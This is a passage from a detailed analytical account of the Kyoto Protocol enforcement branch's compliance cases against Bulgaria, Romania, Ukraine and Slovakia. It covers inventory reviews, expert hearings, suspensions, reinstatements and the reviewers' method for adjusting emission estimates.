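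The numerical tests based on adjustments did not yet apply to these figures, so the question of implementation concerned the national system, and the faulty estimates were evidence that the system was not working. The review report is inconsistent about the estimates. Its summary states that Bulgaria had not prepared them in line with the IPCC's methods, while its conclusions state that "in general" it had. The detailed findings are mixed, with serious faults in the estimates for some important sources. The finding about staff and institutions did not depend on which statement was right.

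### Reforms on paper

At the end of the visit, the reviewers asked Bulgaria for a plan to correct the faults before its next submission, due on 15 April 2010. Bulgaria sent one on 16 November 2009. It promised a second member of staff, named experts in other institutions, and training workshops with Austria's environment agency, two of them marked "if resources are available". It also set out four projects:

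- a method for estimating emissions and removals from land use and forests,
- a recalculation of all earlier years on a consistent basis,
- software for managing the data and preparing the inventory, and
- a study of fluorinated gases, which industry uses in refrigeration among other things.

In February 2010, Bulgaria reported that all four projects had started and that the environment ministry had signed a new agreement with the statistical institute. An agreement with the agriculture ministry followed before the reviewers published their report on 9 March.

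The reviewers acknowledged this progress but objected that, by Bulgaria's own schedule, only the land-use project would produce results in time for the April submission. They also doubted that the projects alone would make the staff more competent, since a contractor can deliver a method or software to an agency that still cannot use it properly. They concluded that the problem remained unresolved.

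### How the branch questioned the experts

The branch decided on 31 March to proceed, and on 8 April Bulgaria asked for a hearing. A week later, the branch invited three experts to its May meeting in Bonn. Tinus Pulles of the Netherlands had been one of the two lead reviewers in Sofia. Marius Taranu of Moldova and Newton Paciornik of Brazil had not been on the review team.

UNFCCC's *Expert advice* (2010) sets out the questions that the branch sent them in advance. It wanted to know:

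- which shortcomings supported the reviewers' conclusions about the submission, and which supported those about institutions and staff,
- what methods the reviewers had used to assess the national system,
- which improvements Bulgaria should make first,
- what information would show that the four projects were improving staff competence and strengthening the institutions, and
- what it would take to verify anything Bulgaria had done since the review report or might do later.

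On 10 May, the branch heard the experts before it heard Bulgaria. Pulles went through the review report, focusing on the national system. Taranu and Paciornik commented on his team's findings and on the branch's questions, and the members then asked all three about Bulgaria's work plan.

Bulgaria's delegation included the head of the environment agency, the official who coordinated the inventory, and Hristo Hristov, the director of the Energy Institute. The delegation described how the ministry and the agency divided the work, the legal framework, the arrangements for ensuring staff competence, and the measures under way. According to the UNFCCC Compliance Committee, Bulgaria acknowledged that it had had difficulties with its institutions and the technical competence of its staff because it lacked money and people, but argued that it had since made significant progress.

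The UNFCCC's report on the meeting lists who spoke and on what subject, but not what each expert answered. The answers appear only in the preliminary finding, which attributes them to the experts as a group, so unlike in Greece's case, the documents do not show whether the experts from outside the review team agreed with Pulles on every point. The secretariat broadcast the meeting online and recorded it, so there was a fuller record.

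According to the branch's summary of their advice, the experts confirmed that Bulgaria's unresolved problems concerned mandatory requirements. They said that Bulgaria could not finish its work plan before the 2010 submission was due, and that it had not acted on many recommendations from earlier reviews. They considered another visit necessary and advised that significant improvements in the quality of the submissions would not be evident until reviewers examined the 2011 submission.

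### The preliminary finding and the final decision

On 12 May, the branch adopted a preliminary finding of non-compliance by consensus. It said it was "encouraged by the progress reported" and impressed by Bulgaria's commitment, but that questions remained about whether Bulgaria had fully carried out its measures. It also pointed out that reviewers of Bulgaria's initial report and its 2007 and 2008 inventories had called for substantial improvements.

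The enforcement branch reasoned as it had in the Greek case. Bulgaria was in breach when the reviewers finished their report in March, and the information it gave about its later steps was not enough for the branch to conclude that it had solved the problem. The branch required further progress and, as with Greece, a new visit combined with a review of an inventory produced by Bulgaria's national system.

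The case against Bulgaria was stronger than the one against Greece, though. Greece had presented a finished but untested design, while Bulgaria's reforms were both untested and incomplete. The enforcement branch could tell they were incomplete from Bulgaria's own timetable, without visiting the country.

In its mid-June reply, Bulgaria reported further measures and asked the branch to delete or revise the sentence about the 2011 submission. If the branch had treated the experts' forecast in that sentence as a condition, Bulgaria might have remained suspended into 2012, because the submission was not due until April 2011 and a review could take almost a year.

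On 28 June, 110 days after the committee received the question, the branch confirmed the finding by consensus and suspended Bulgaria's eligibility. It kept the disputed sentence, explaining that it was entitled to seek expert advice and had summarised what it considered most important. It added that the advice did "not in any way prevent" Bulgaria from requesting reinstatement whenever it saw fit, so the forecast could no longer serve as a minimum period of suspension.

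Bulgaria was still dissatisfied. In comments dated 5 August, Bulgaria (2010) wrote that it had never questioned the branch's right to take advice, which the branch had defended, but only whether the branch had quoted the experts objectively and correctly. But the comments do not give another version of what the experts had said, so they offer no reason to think the summary was wrong.

Bulgaria mainly complained that the branch had relied on the 2009 visit and had not considered the "fundamental actions" taken since then. It also objected to the expedited procedure, which in its view made confirmation of a preliminary finding inevitable. It wanted enough time between the two decisions for a state to demonstrate progress that could change the outcome. According to the UNFCCC's report on the meeting, Bulgaria had raised this second objection orally on 28 June, but the branch declined to consider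 it then because the rules limited that stage to points in the written reply.

### Whether the branch could have verified the reforms

The branch described the reforms in its finding and explained why they were not enough, but it did not go through them one by one or indicate which it accepted as complete. It could have checked the documents for a signed agreement with the statistical institute and asked the official who coordinated the inventory, who was in the room, about staffing. A list of completed and outstanding measures would have addressed part of Bulgaria's complaint and shown the next reviewers where to look.

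Counting the improvements Bulgaria made after the review would not have changed the result. Bulgaria's later plan dates its new agreements with the interior and economy ministries to 8 and 14 June 2010, about a month after the hearing. The regulation that gave the system a legal basis did not enter into force until 21 September. In August, Bulgaria was still preparing to resubmit the tables and written report of its 2010 inventory.

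The branch also could not tell from the documents whether people were following them. Bulgaria's 2009 quality-control plan had existed mainly on paper, so the branch had a specific reason to be cautious about new agreements. The omission of coke shows that a visit could reveal more than documents. A comparison with European energy statistics suggested that something was missing, but the reviewers arrived at the figure of about a third by going through the calculation with Bulgarian officials, which the branch's members could not have done in Bonn.

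They also could not have waited for others to do it. When reviewers returned to Bulgaria that autumn, their report came out 56 days after their visit began. The final decision came only 47 days after the preliminary finding, so even if a team had started work in Sofia on the day of that finding, its report would probably have come too late.

Bulgaria was therefore right, as Greece had been, that the procedure gave a state little chance to prove a recent reform. But a longer interval would have let a state that was already eligible keep trading on unreliable accounts. Bulgaria was also not short of time. Reviewers had been pointing out weaknesses since 2007, and the team that visited in 2009 had given it two further opportunities to respond before raising a question.

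### Bulgaria's account of the causes

Bulgaria had until 1 October to submit its plan for correcting the breach. The first version, sent on 12 August, consisted largely of corrective measures. On 16 September, according to the UNFCCC's report on the meeting, the branch found the plan incomplete, in particular because it did not analyse the causes of the breach.

Bulgaria's *Compliance Action Plan* (2010), submitted on the last permitted day, explains the problems with the inventory. Until 2006, the Energy Institute had prepared the inventories under contract. In January 2007, the environment minister transferred the work to the agency without providing training or enough staff. One official worked in the inventory unit until December 2008, when a second joined. The second left on 13 April 2009, the day Bulgaria submitted the inventory that led to the case. The expert responsible for greenhouse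 gases had gone on maternity leave that February, and the agency did not appoint a replacement. The unit never had a head. In late 2007, the agency had drawn up specifications for software and for recalculating earlier years, but the ministry left the work unfunded for more than two years.

This explanation was more candid than Greece's, but also convenient for its authors, who placed most of the blame on the previous government. The dates and vacancies they listed fit what the reviewers had seen in Sofia. The underlying mistake resembled Greece's, since both governments had moved the inventory to a new body without securing the old one's knowledge. In Bulgaria, that knowledge may have been easier to recover than the agency's answers to the reviewers suggested. The Energy Institute still existed, its director had represented Bulgaria at the hearing, and by August 2010 Bulgaria had rehired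 it as a consultant.

On 25 October, the branch postponed its assessment of the plan until the next review report was out, because it thought the report could make the assessment more effective (UNFCCC, *Decision to defer the completion of the review and assessment*, 2010). Reviewers had completed their second visit, from 4 to 9 October.

### The second visit and reinstatement

The new report appeared on 29 November 2010. The reviewers concluded that the national system now performed its required functions, that Bulgaria had enough competent staff to plan and prepare an inventory every year, and that the arrangements under the September regulation were fully operational. That regulation had been in force for 13 days when the reviewers arrived. They raised no question of implementation, and on 2 December Bulgaria asked for its eligibility to be restored.

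Bulgaria waited 64 days for an answer, compared with 17 days for Greece when it made the same request. The enforcement branch tried to decide electronically but failed because its members could not reconcile the review report's favourable conclusion with the recommendations elsewhere in the report. They met in Bonn on 3 and 4 February 2011 and questioned the two lead reviewers, Michael Strogies and Tatiana Tugui, along with Bulgarian officials.

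Members were concerned that Bulgaria had resubmitted parts of its 2010 inventory many times after the deadline, including during and after the visit. The tables no longer matched the written report, and Bulgaria had not explained its recalculations in writing. The reviewers answered that the changes reflected better methods and data and had made the inventory more reliable. They added that Bulgaria's responses to their requests showed an improved capacity to perform on time. The second answer is less convincing. Revising figures quickly when reviewers ask shows that an agency is responsive, but the guidelines required a sound inventory by the deadline.

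The branch also asked whether the system would last, since it relied heavily on consultants with short contracts. The reviewers thought the system could be sustained if these arrangements continued, and Bulgaria said it was committed to hiring the same consultants for another two years. The branch accepted this, although it was weaker evidence of continuity than the five-year contract Greece had signed with its university.

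On 4 February, the branch restored Bulgaria's eligibility by consensus, 221 days after suspending it. The UNFCCC Compliance Committee records that Bulgaria had still not carried out every measure in its plan, and that the branch urged it to finish them and report on them with its 2011 submission. Unfinished measures had counted against Bulgaria in May 2010, but they did not prevent reinstatement because reviewers had since seen the system at work. The legal test was whether the system performed its functions, and the state of the reforms had been only indirect evidence of that before anyone examined the system itself. Reviewers had reached a favourable conclusion on the 2010 submission, a year earlier than the experts had forecast at the hearing.

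The branch was less satisfied with the review report than with Bulgaria, because it thought the report did not clearly explain why unresolved problems had not led to a question of implementation. It saw this as a wider fault in the review process. Members proposed that future reports list each problem, state whether it concerned a mandatory requirement and, where the review team raised no question about an unresolved problem, explain why. Members also said that they had difficulty with the reporting rules on land use and asked the secretariat to look into a workshop, according to the UNFCCC's report on the meeting. The branch's vice-chairperson attended a meeting of lead reviewers that March, and in October the full committee agreed to bring the proposal on review reports to governments' attention, as the UNFCCC records in the committee's annual report.

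## Romania and Ukraine in 2011

The reporting rules on land use, which had troubled members of the enforcement branch in Bulgaria's case, were central to two new cases in 2011. Reviewers had examined the inventories that Romania and Ukraine submitted in April 2010 and raised a question about each country's national system. The Compliance Committee received the Romanian case on 12 May 2011 and the Ukrainian case on 6 June.

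These inventories, which ran up to 2008, were the first subject to the numerical tests. Neither country came near the single-year limit of 7 per cent. The adjustments in UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the annual submission of Romania* (2011) raised the country's 2008 emissions by 0.01 per cent, and those in UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the annual submission of Ukraine* (2011) raised Ukraine's by 0.3 per cent. The tests left out forests and other land use, where both inventories were weakest, but reviewers could still act on faults there because the duty to have a working national system also covered land use.

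### Romania's estimates and its forests

Fourteen experts reviewed Romania's submission in Bonn from 20 to 25 September 2010. They had little to criticise in the system's design. Official documents clearly defined who did what, and the environmental protection agency kept a central archive. In practice, though, the system failed to perform two functions that the guidelines required:

- preparing estimates by the IPCC's methods, with suitable methods for key source categories, and
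- collecting enough activity data, process information and emission factors to support those methods.

The IPCC's tier 1 methods multiply basic statistics by default emission factors, while its higher tiers use national data and more detailed calculations. States were supposed to use higher tiers for their key categories, but Romania used tier 1 for every category in energy, agriculture and waste. Some of its default factors were also doubtful. For methane from sheep, it used the developing-country figure of 5 kilograms per animal a year instead of the developed-country figure of 8 kilograms, and could not justify the choice. After the review week, Romania sent corrected estimates for this and other sources. The corrections raised its estimated 2008 emissions by 7.0 Mt, or 4.8 per cent, and its commitment period reserve by about 35 million units.

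The forest figures were harder to correct. States had to report on planting and clearing forest, and they could choose to count the management of existing forest too, as Romania did. It reported that its managed forests absorbed 36.2 Mt in 2008, equal to almost a quarter of its emissions, but it had calculated this figure with a tier 1 method. In the main inventory, its growth rates for the principal tree species came from a national forest survey published in 1985.

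Romania had also left the dead wood and litter in its managed forests out of its calculation. The rules divide a forest's carbon into pools, such as living trees, dead wood, litter and soil. A state had to estimate the change in each pool or give verifiable information that the pool was not a net source of emissions, and Romania did neither for these two. Without this rule, a state could have counted only the pools that were gaining carbon.

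The areas of land did not add up either. Romania reported changes in forest area twice, once in the main inventory and once in the separate tables that the Protocol required:

| Change, 1989–2008 | Main inventory | Kyoto tables |
|---|---|---|
| Land converted to forest | 664,400 hectares | 28,160 hectares |
| Forest converted to other uses | 485,400 hectares | 3,800 hectares |

Romania explained that its Kyoto figure for new forest covered only land whose official status had changed. It also said that the law allowed forest to be converted only to settlements. But the main inventory showed 17,350 hectares converted to settlements alone, more than four times the area in the Kyoto tables. The reviewers concluded that Romania might be underestimating its emissions from deforestation. Romania also had no estimates for cropland and grassland, which together made up 61.7 per cent of the country.

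Romania's inventory staff knew about the deficiencies and drew up improvement plans every year, but lacked the money to carry them out. When the reviewers asked what would change, Romania sent a list of studies with deadlines and, later, their budgets. The reviewers welcomed the list but doubted the schedule. Most results would arrive only in 2012, earlier plans had failed, and Romania had indicated no specific change to its inventory system.

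### Romania's defence and the final decision

At the hearing on 7 July 2011, Romania said it had secured or committed funding for all the measures, was adding a significant number of staff and had started five studies. It asked the enforcement branch to drop the case or refer it to the facilitative branch.

The enforcement branch had invited four experts, two of them from the review team. According to the UNFCCC Compliance Committee, they described "a combination of severe unresolved problems across sectors" and a lack of progress on earlier recommendations. They thought the five studies could solve the problems, but Romania had told them too little about the studies' design for them to judge. They said reviewers would need to examine an inventory that used the results, and found it difficult to see how Romania could make the improvements before 2012.

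The next day, the branch adopted a preliminary finding of non-compliance, using the same reasoning as in the Greek and Bulgarian cases. It called for a visit to Romania together with a review of a new inventory that showed substantial progress.

The branch also refused to refer the case, reasoning that referral was not appropriate while problems with mandatory requirements remained. This reasoning left very little room for referring any case, because only such problems became questions of implementation.

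Romania had raised factual objections to particular paragraphs of the review report. The branch replied in July that Romania should have raised them when it commented on the draft. Taken literally, this meant that a state's sound factual argument could be rejected because it came late. The branch took a better position in its final decision, since a late correction can still be true. It clarified that it had considered all the factual arguments when it decided the substance of the case, but that it had no mandate to assess whether the review report had reflected Romania's views correctly.

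Romania also argued that the proceedings violated due process, equal treatment and proportionality. The branch answered that its procedures incorporated these principles and accounted for the seriousness of a breach by attaching different consequences to different categories. On this view, governments had decided what was proportionate when they wrote the rules, so the branch could not consider whether suspension was too severe for the particular faults in Romania's system.

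The branch confirmed the finding by consensus on 27 August 2011, 107 days after the committee received the question. It appreciated the improvements that Romania reported in its 2011 inventory, but reviewers had not yet examined that inventory.

### Ukraine's missing data

Fifteen experts had reviewed Ukraine's submission in Bonn from 30 August to 4 September 2010. They found more failures than their colleagues had found in Romania. Ukraine's national system had not adequately performed six functions:

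1. ensuring enough capacity to collect data,
2. preparing the inventory and supplementary information on time,
3. using the IPCC's methods, with suitable methods for key categories,
4. collecting the data needed to support those methods,
5. giving reviewers access to all the archived information behind the inventory, and
6. responding to reviewers' requests for clarification.

In the energy and industrial sectors, the reviewers often could not check how Ukraine had arrived at its figures. Ukraine had not provided an energy balance, which accounts for the fuel entering and leaving an economy, or a similar balance for coke, though earlier reviewers had asked for both. It had also classified the activity data for 17 industrial categories as confidential, because its law protected production figures in industries with only a few plants. The number of confidential categories had risen since the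 year before.

Ukraine told the reviewers in Bonn that they could see confidential data only during a visit to the country, but the rules gave reviewers the same right of access in a centralised review. After the review week, Ukraine agreed to provide the data if the secretariat made an official request. It later told the enforcement branch that the delay had resulted from miscommunication. Whatever the cause, the reviewers had been unable to assess the accuracy of many estimates.

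Ukraine had almost no data on fluorinated gases. For one group of them, hydrofluorocarbons, it reported 27,478 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, all from a single gas used in refrigeration. The reviewers estimated emissions from the missing uses based on average emission rates in eleven other former communist countries and arrived at about 1.1 million tonnes, 40 times as much. Ukraine accepted the adjustments, which had little effect on its national emissions of 428 million tonnes.

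As in Romania, the most serious problems concerned land. Ukraine's tables gave its forest area in 2008 as 9.96 million hectares, while its written report gave 10.57 million. Ukraine attributed the difference to a mistake in the report. The two documents also differed on other types of land, and the reviewers suspected that Ukraine had counted some areas twice or left some out.

Ukraine's estimate for cropland soils mattered even more. Ukraine had developed its own method, based on the flow of nitrogen through the soil. The method showed the soils going from absorbing 11.3 Mt in 1990 to emitting 41.8 Mt in 2008, although the area of cropland had shrunk slightly. Earlier reviewers had recommended checking the method against one of the IPCC's, preferably a tier 2 method, but Ukraine had not done so. The reviewers therefore could not tell whether the change was real.

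The Protocol also required Ukraine to identify the land on which it had planted, cleared or managed forest, and Ukraine could not. Its figures for emissions from deforestation varied widely, which suggests how much this mattered. It first reported 1.26 Mt, then reduced the figure to 0.15 Mt after the review week. The 2011 submission gave 4.57 Mt, according to a correction to UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the annual submission of Ukraine* for that year. These changes are much more likely to have come from new data or methods than from changes in how much forest Ukraine cleared.

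### Ukraine's request to wait

At the hearing on 24 August 2011, Ukraine blamed the economic crisis for delays in funding research and said its national system was now financially secure. It said it had left many sources out of the 2010 inventory because it had put its limited resources into other categories. The 2011 inventory had far fewer gaps, and four fully funded research projects, two of them on land use, were due to finish that year.

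Ukraine and Romania had both told reviewers they would pay for some of the improvements by selling surplus emission units. Suspension could therefore have delayed the improvements it was meant to encourage, but by the time of the hearings both governments said they had the money.

The four experts at Ukraine's hearing, two of them from the review team, were more optimistic than those who had advised on Romania. They said Ukraine might solve its problems fairly quickly, in its 2011 or 2012 submission. Their main concern was whether the national system could keep producing accurate and complete information on land use. Like the experts in the other cases, they wanted reviewers to examine an inventory before anyone declared the system sound.

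A review team was due to visit Ukraine from 10 to 15 October to examine its 2011 submission, and Ukraine asked the enforcement branch to defer its decision until the team had given initial feedback. The branch refused in its preliminary finding on 25 August, saying that the circumstances did not justify an extension under Section IX of the compliance procedures.

Ukraine asked again on 2 September. A week later, members began an electronic vote on a draft decision to defer, but the draft did not win the required majorities, according to the UNFCCC. In its final decision, the UNFCCC Compliance Committee gave a different reason for refusing, which was that the clause on extensions did not apply to the expedited procedure. It added that it could not make an exception for a former communist state unless the meeting of the Parties had allowed one under Article 3(6), which Croatia had also been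 unable to rely on.

The second reading of the extension clause fits the text better, because the expedited rules contain no such clause. But the branch had already exceeded the expedited time limits. It held the hearing three weeks after Ukraine's written submission instead of two, because it could not assemble enough members earlier. The full committee later agreed that the branch should delay a decision only as a last resort and for overriding reasons. The lack of a quorum meets that standard, since the branch cannot act without one. An imminent review visit is a more debatable reason.

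The branch confirmed its finding by consensus on 12 October, the third day of the visit and 128 days after the committee had received the question. It could have had the reviewers' first impressions by waiting only a few more days, but they would have been provisional. It would have had to wait until January for a finished report, while Ukraine continued to trade.

With hindsight, the refusal hurt Ukraine, which spent almost five months suspended over a problem that, on the reviewers' evidence, it had solved by the first week. The reviewers concluded that Ukraine had shown during the week of the visit that its national system performed the required functions.

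Slow reviews contributed to this outcome. The report on Romania's 2010 submission came out 26 days after the one-year limit, and the report on Ukraine's was 49 days late. That year, 18 of the 38 review reports were late. By the time the branch heard the two cases, both states had already replaced the inventories it was judging. Ukraine complained about the delay, but the branch said it had no mandate to decide whether reviewers had followed their guidelines.

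### Why Ukraine returned to trading first

Ukraine was suspended more than six weeks after Romania but regained its eligibility four months earlier. The dates in the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X Concerning the Request for Reinstatement* (2012), which restored Romania's eligibility, and in the corresponding decision on Ukraine show where the time went:

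| Interval | Romania | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension to end of review visit | 35 days (27 August to 1 October 2011) | 3 days (12 to 15 October 2011) |
| End of visit to review report | 149 days (to 27 February 2012) | 90 days (to 13 January 2012) |
| Report to request for reinstatement | 25 days (to 23 March) | 10 days (to 23 January) |
| Request to reinstatement | 112 days (to 13 July) | 46 days (to 9 March) |
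| Total | 321 days | 149 days |

Romania took longer than Ukraine at every stage, and the largest difference, 66 days, arose after each state had asked the enforcement branch to restore its eligibility. Ukraine applied in time for the branch's February meeting and received a decision at the next, on 8 and 9 March. Romania applied two weeks after the March meeting, and the branch considered its request at the next meeting, in July. If Romania had applied within ten days of its review report, as Ukraine did, its request would have arrived on the first day of the March meeting, though the branch might still have needed longer to consult experts.

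The next largest difference, 59 days, was in the time taken to finish the review reports. The decisions do not explain why Romania's report took longer. The secretariat had attributed many of the delays in the previous round to long exchanges between reviewers and states, and such exchanges may have caused this delay too.

The compliance plans do not explain the difference. Romania submitted its plan on 2 November 2011 and Ukraine on 7 December, and the branch accepted each at the first attempt, whereas Greece and Bulgaria had to revise theirs. The reviewers also reached broadly similar conclusions about the two systems. They found that both performed their required functions and that both states had significantly improved their reporting on forests, and they raised no question of implementation in either case.

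The reviewers did make many recommendations, though, which caused the same difficulty as in Bulgaria's case. At its February meeting, the enforcement branch could not tell from the report on Ukraine whether the remaining faults still amounted to a breach. It postponed the decision and invited two members of the review team to explain.

The experts recommended that Ukraine use a computerised mapping database to track changes in land use, no later than its 2014 submission. They said Ukraine would need the database for accurate accounts at the end of the commitment period, which was when it had chosen to settle its forest accounts. Until then, it could use other sources as long as it kept the data consistent, as it had in the 2011 submission. According to the UNFCCC Compliance Committee, the experts also advised that the measures planned for 2012 and 2013 would improve the inventory further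 but that the system did not need them to perform its functions.

In July, three experts, two of whom had reviewed Romania's 2011 submission, gave similar advice on the country. They said that its system met the mandatory requirements and that the recommendations were meant to improve it further. Romania had left some information out of its submission but produced it during the visit, which they took as evidence that the system worked. This was more progress than the experts at the 2011 hearing had expected, since they had doubted that the improvements would be visible before the 2012 submission.

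The branch reinstated both states by consensus before either had carried out its whole plan, and urged them to finish. The lengths of the two suspensions are therefore a poor measure of how long the repairs took. Romania spent 286 of its 321 days of suspension waiting after the reviewers had left the country, and Ukraine spent 146 of its 149 days the same way.

### Ukraine's second case, after the commitment period

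Ukraine came before the branch again in 2016, this time over its final accounts. After the commitment period ended in 2012, states had extra time, called the true-up period, to acquire any units they still needed and retire enough to cover their emissions. Each state then had to submit a report so that reviewers could compare its retired units with its total emissions for the five years.

The Climate Litigation Database entry *Non-compliance Procedure of Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol II* describes two questions that arose from the April 2016 review report. One concerned Ukraine's true-up report, which was late and did not match the records in the international transaction log. The other concerned its emission target, because Ukraine had not retired enough units to cover its emissions.

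This second failure did not necessarily mean that Ukraine had emitted too much. Its target was to stay at the 1990 level, and its emissions in 2008 were 54 per cent below that. It almost certainly had more than enough units and had failed to complete the accounting, which was required however low its emissions were.

On 7 September 2016, the enforcement branch found that Ukraine had not complied with its reporting duties under Article 7 of the Protocol, and required a plan to correct the breach. The plan and progress reports were the main consequence still available. Suspension from emissions trading had little practical effect because the time for trading units from the first commitment period had passed. The penalty of 1.3 tonnes for each tonne of excess emissions had to be deducted from a later assigned amount, but the Doha Amendment, which set new limits for 2013 to 2020, did not enter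 into force until 31 December 2020.

Ukraine submitted its plan in December 2016. *Ukrainian Intervention* (2017), a statement by the Ministry of Ecology and Natural Resources for the branch's September meeting in Bonn, dates the first progress report to 30 March 2017. A second report followed in July, along with a revised true-up report. On 6 September 2017, the branch concluded that there was no longer a question of implementation and closed the case.

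Correcting the accounts took one day less than a year from the branch's decision, compared with the 149 days of Ukraine's suspension in 2011 and 2012. The weaker consequence may have reduced the pressure to act quickly. But the two periods are not directly comparable, because in 2011 Ukraine had made its improvements before the suspension began, while in 2016 it still had to produce a corrected report.

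## Slovakia and the emissions figures calculated by reviewers

Slovakia's case depended partly on adjustments that reviewers had made to its emissions figures. Reviewers had also adjusted some of Romania's and Ukraine's figures, but neither of those cases depended on the adjustments. On 17 April 2012, Slovakia rejected 14 adjustments to its emissions figures for 2008 and 2009, so the enforcement branch had to decide whether to use the reviewers' figures in Slovakia's accounts. The reviewers also questioned Slovakia's national system, and the Compliance Committee received both matters on 9 May.

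### How reviewers replaced a figure

Decision 20/CMP.1, which the UNFCCC published with the other Montreal decisions, sets out the method. Reviewers could calculate an adjustment only if a problem they had listed remained after the state had been given six weeks to explain or revise its figures. They could do so when the state had explained a figure too poorly for them to judge it, without having to prove that the figure was too low.

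If only one input was faulty, such as an emission factor, reviewers were supposed to replace that input and keep the rest of the calculation. If they had to replace the whole estimate, they chose from five methods, in this order of preference:

1. Use the IPCC's tier 1 method.
2. Extrapolate from the state's own estimates for other years.
3. Extrapolate with the help of a related quantity, such as population or economic output.
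4. Infer the figure from another gas or source in the same inventory.
5. Apply an average rate from a group of comparable countries, such as emissions per head.

Reviewers were to prefer the state's data unless those data had caused the problem. Under the decision, they were not to generate their own data or spend a long time searching for other national data. An adjustment was therefore a workable substitute for the state's estimate, but a state with good data could usually produce a better estimate itself.

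The last step made the result cautious:

adjusted estimate = M × CF

M is the replacement input or estimate, and CF is the conservativeness factor, a multiplier that depends on how uncertain that kind of figure normally is.

| Uncertainty | Factor for emissions in the base year | Factor for emissions in 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Over 10% and up to 30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
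| Over 30% and up to 50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Over 50% and up to 100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

The factors for 2008–2012 correspond to the 75th percentile of the uncertainty range, and those for the base year to the 25th. If M is a fair central estimate, there is still about a one in four chance that true emissions in 2008–2012 were higher than the adjusted figure. The factor is a moderate allowance for uncertainty, well short of a worst case. Reviewers could depart from it if they thought the result too cautious or not cautious enough, but they had to justify this in their report. They could not apply an adjustment that favoured the state.

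The largest adjustment in UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the annual submission of Slovakia* (2012) shows how this worked. Slovakia had reported that its petrol vehicles emitted 117 tonnes of nitrous oxide in 2008. The reviewers took Slovakia's figure for petrol consumption, 28,539.95 terajoules, and multiplied it by the IPCC's default emission factor of 20 kilograms per terajoule and a conservativeness factor of 1.21:

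28,539.95 × 20 × 1.21 = 690,667 kilograms, or about 691 tonnes

Under the Protocol, a tonne of nitrous oxide counted as 310 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The adjustment therefore raised these emissions from 36,289 to 214,107 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. About 141,000 tonnes of the increase came from the default emission factor, which was almost five times Slovakia's own factor of 4.03. The conservativeness factor added the other 37,000 tonnes.

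### The disputed estimates

Six experts reviewed Slovakia's inventory in Bratislava from 22 to 27 August 2011. Tinus Pulles, one of the two lead reviewers, had advised the branch on Bulgaria.

Slovakia calculated its road emissions with COPERT IV, a European computer model that uses data on vehicles, speeds and mileage. Slovakia's emission factors for petrol in 2008 were 17.8 per cent lower for methane and 20.5 per cent lower for nitrous oxide than in the previous year's submission. When the reviewers asked why, Slovakia could not give a satisfactory answer, because the model calculated the factors itself.

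The reviewers handed over their list of problems on the last day of the visit. In October, Slovakia responded with new estimates from a later version of the model. The reviewers had asked about methane and nitrous oxide, but Slovakia had also changed its carbon dioxide estimates and fuel data. It still had not explained the values it had entered into the model, and its fuel data did not match the figures from the national statistical office. The reviewers decided that they could not properly assess the estimates for any of the three gases.

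The other five adjustments concerned fluorinated gases. Slovakia had reported no emissions of these gases from foam, aerosols and medical inhalers, or solvents. For fire extinguishers, it had reported hydrofluorocarbons but no perfluorocarbons or sulphur hexafluoride. The reviewers doubted this because other countries in the region reported such emissions. In October, Slovakia added 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for foam and left the other entries at zero. The reviewers then used the fifth method, in which they calculated average emissions per head in other former communist countries and multiplied them by Slovakia's population and a factor of 1.21.

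The table compares Slovakia's figures from October 2011 with the reviewers' figures, in thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

| Source | Slovakia, 2008 | Reviewers, 2008 | Slovakia, 2009 | Reviewers, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol: carbon dioxide | 2,074.8 | 2,103.8 | 1,965.8 | 1,995.9 |
| Petrol: nitrous oxide | 36.3 | 214.1 | 35.5 | 203.1 |
| Diesel: carbon dioxide | 4,321.7 | 4,401.9 | 3,930.3 | 3,979.6 |
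| Diesel: nitrous oxide | 28.4 | 88.4 | 26.3 | 79.9 |
| Other road fuels: methane and nitrous oxide | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Foam | 0.01 | 23.9 | 0.01 | 23.9 |
| Aerosols and inhalers | 0 | 15.5 | 0 | 15.6 |
| Fire extinguishers: the two missing gases | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Solvents | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| **National total, all sources** | **48,195.2** | **48,591.2** | **43,393.1** | **43,743.0** |

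The adjustments added 396,000 tonnes to Slovakia's 2008 emissions and 350,000 tonnes to its 2009 emissions. That was 0.8 per cent in each year, far below the 7 per cent at which an inventory failed the single-year test. The adjustments also raised Slovakia's commitment period reserve by about 1.75 million units.

### Slovakia's objections

Slovakia sent its rejection on the last day allowed for comments on the draft report. The country complained that the draft had arrived on 20 March 2012 instead of 5 December 2011, too late for Slovakia to act on all the recommendations in its next inventory.

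Slovakia admitted that its report on road transport had not been transparent enough, but denied that it had underestimated emissions. It pointed out that the reviewers' method gave lower figures than its own for several estimates, including methane from petrol and diesel. The reviewers had left those results out because the rules did not allow adjustments in the state's favour. Since reviewers kept only the increases, an adjusted total could be more cautious than the conservativeness factors suggest, although this did not show that Slovakia's nitrous oxide figures were right.

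Slovakia's argument about carbon dioxide from diesel was stronger, because its emission factor of 74.15 tonnes per terajoule was already slightly higher than the IPCC's default of 74.00. The reviewers' factor exceeded Slovakia's only because they multiplied the default by 1.02, which gave 75.48. This adjustment added 80,000 tonnes for 2008, a fifth of the whole gap.

Slovakia also objected that the reviewers had replaced a detailed tier 3 method with a tier 1 method. A detailed method is usually more accurate, but only if its inputs are right, and Slovakia had not given the reviewers the information they needed to check the inputs. The rules also put tier 1 first among the replacement methods.

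In its written submission to the branch in July, Slovakia (2012) compared its 2009 emission factors for road transport with those of nine other European countries. For nitrous oxide from petrol, the other countries' factors ranged from 1.14 kilograms per terajoule in Switzerland to 18.04 in the Czech Republic, and Slovakia's was 4.17. The reviewers' default of 20 was higher than all of these, even before the reviewers multiplied it by 1.21. The comparison was good evidence that the adjusted figure was too high for Slovakia, but it could not show that 4.17 was correct.

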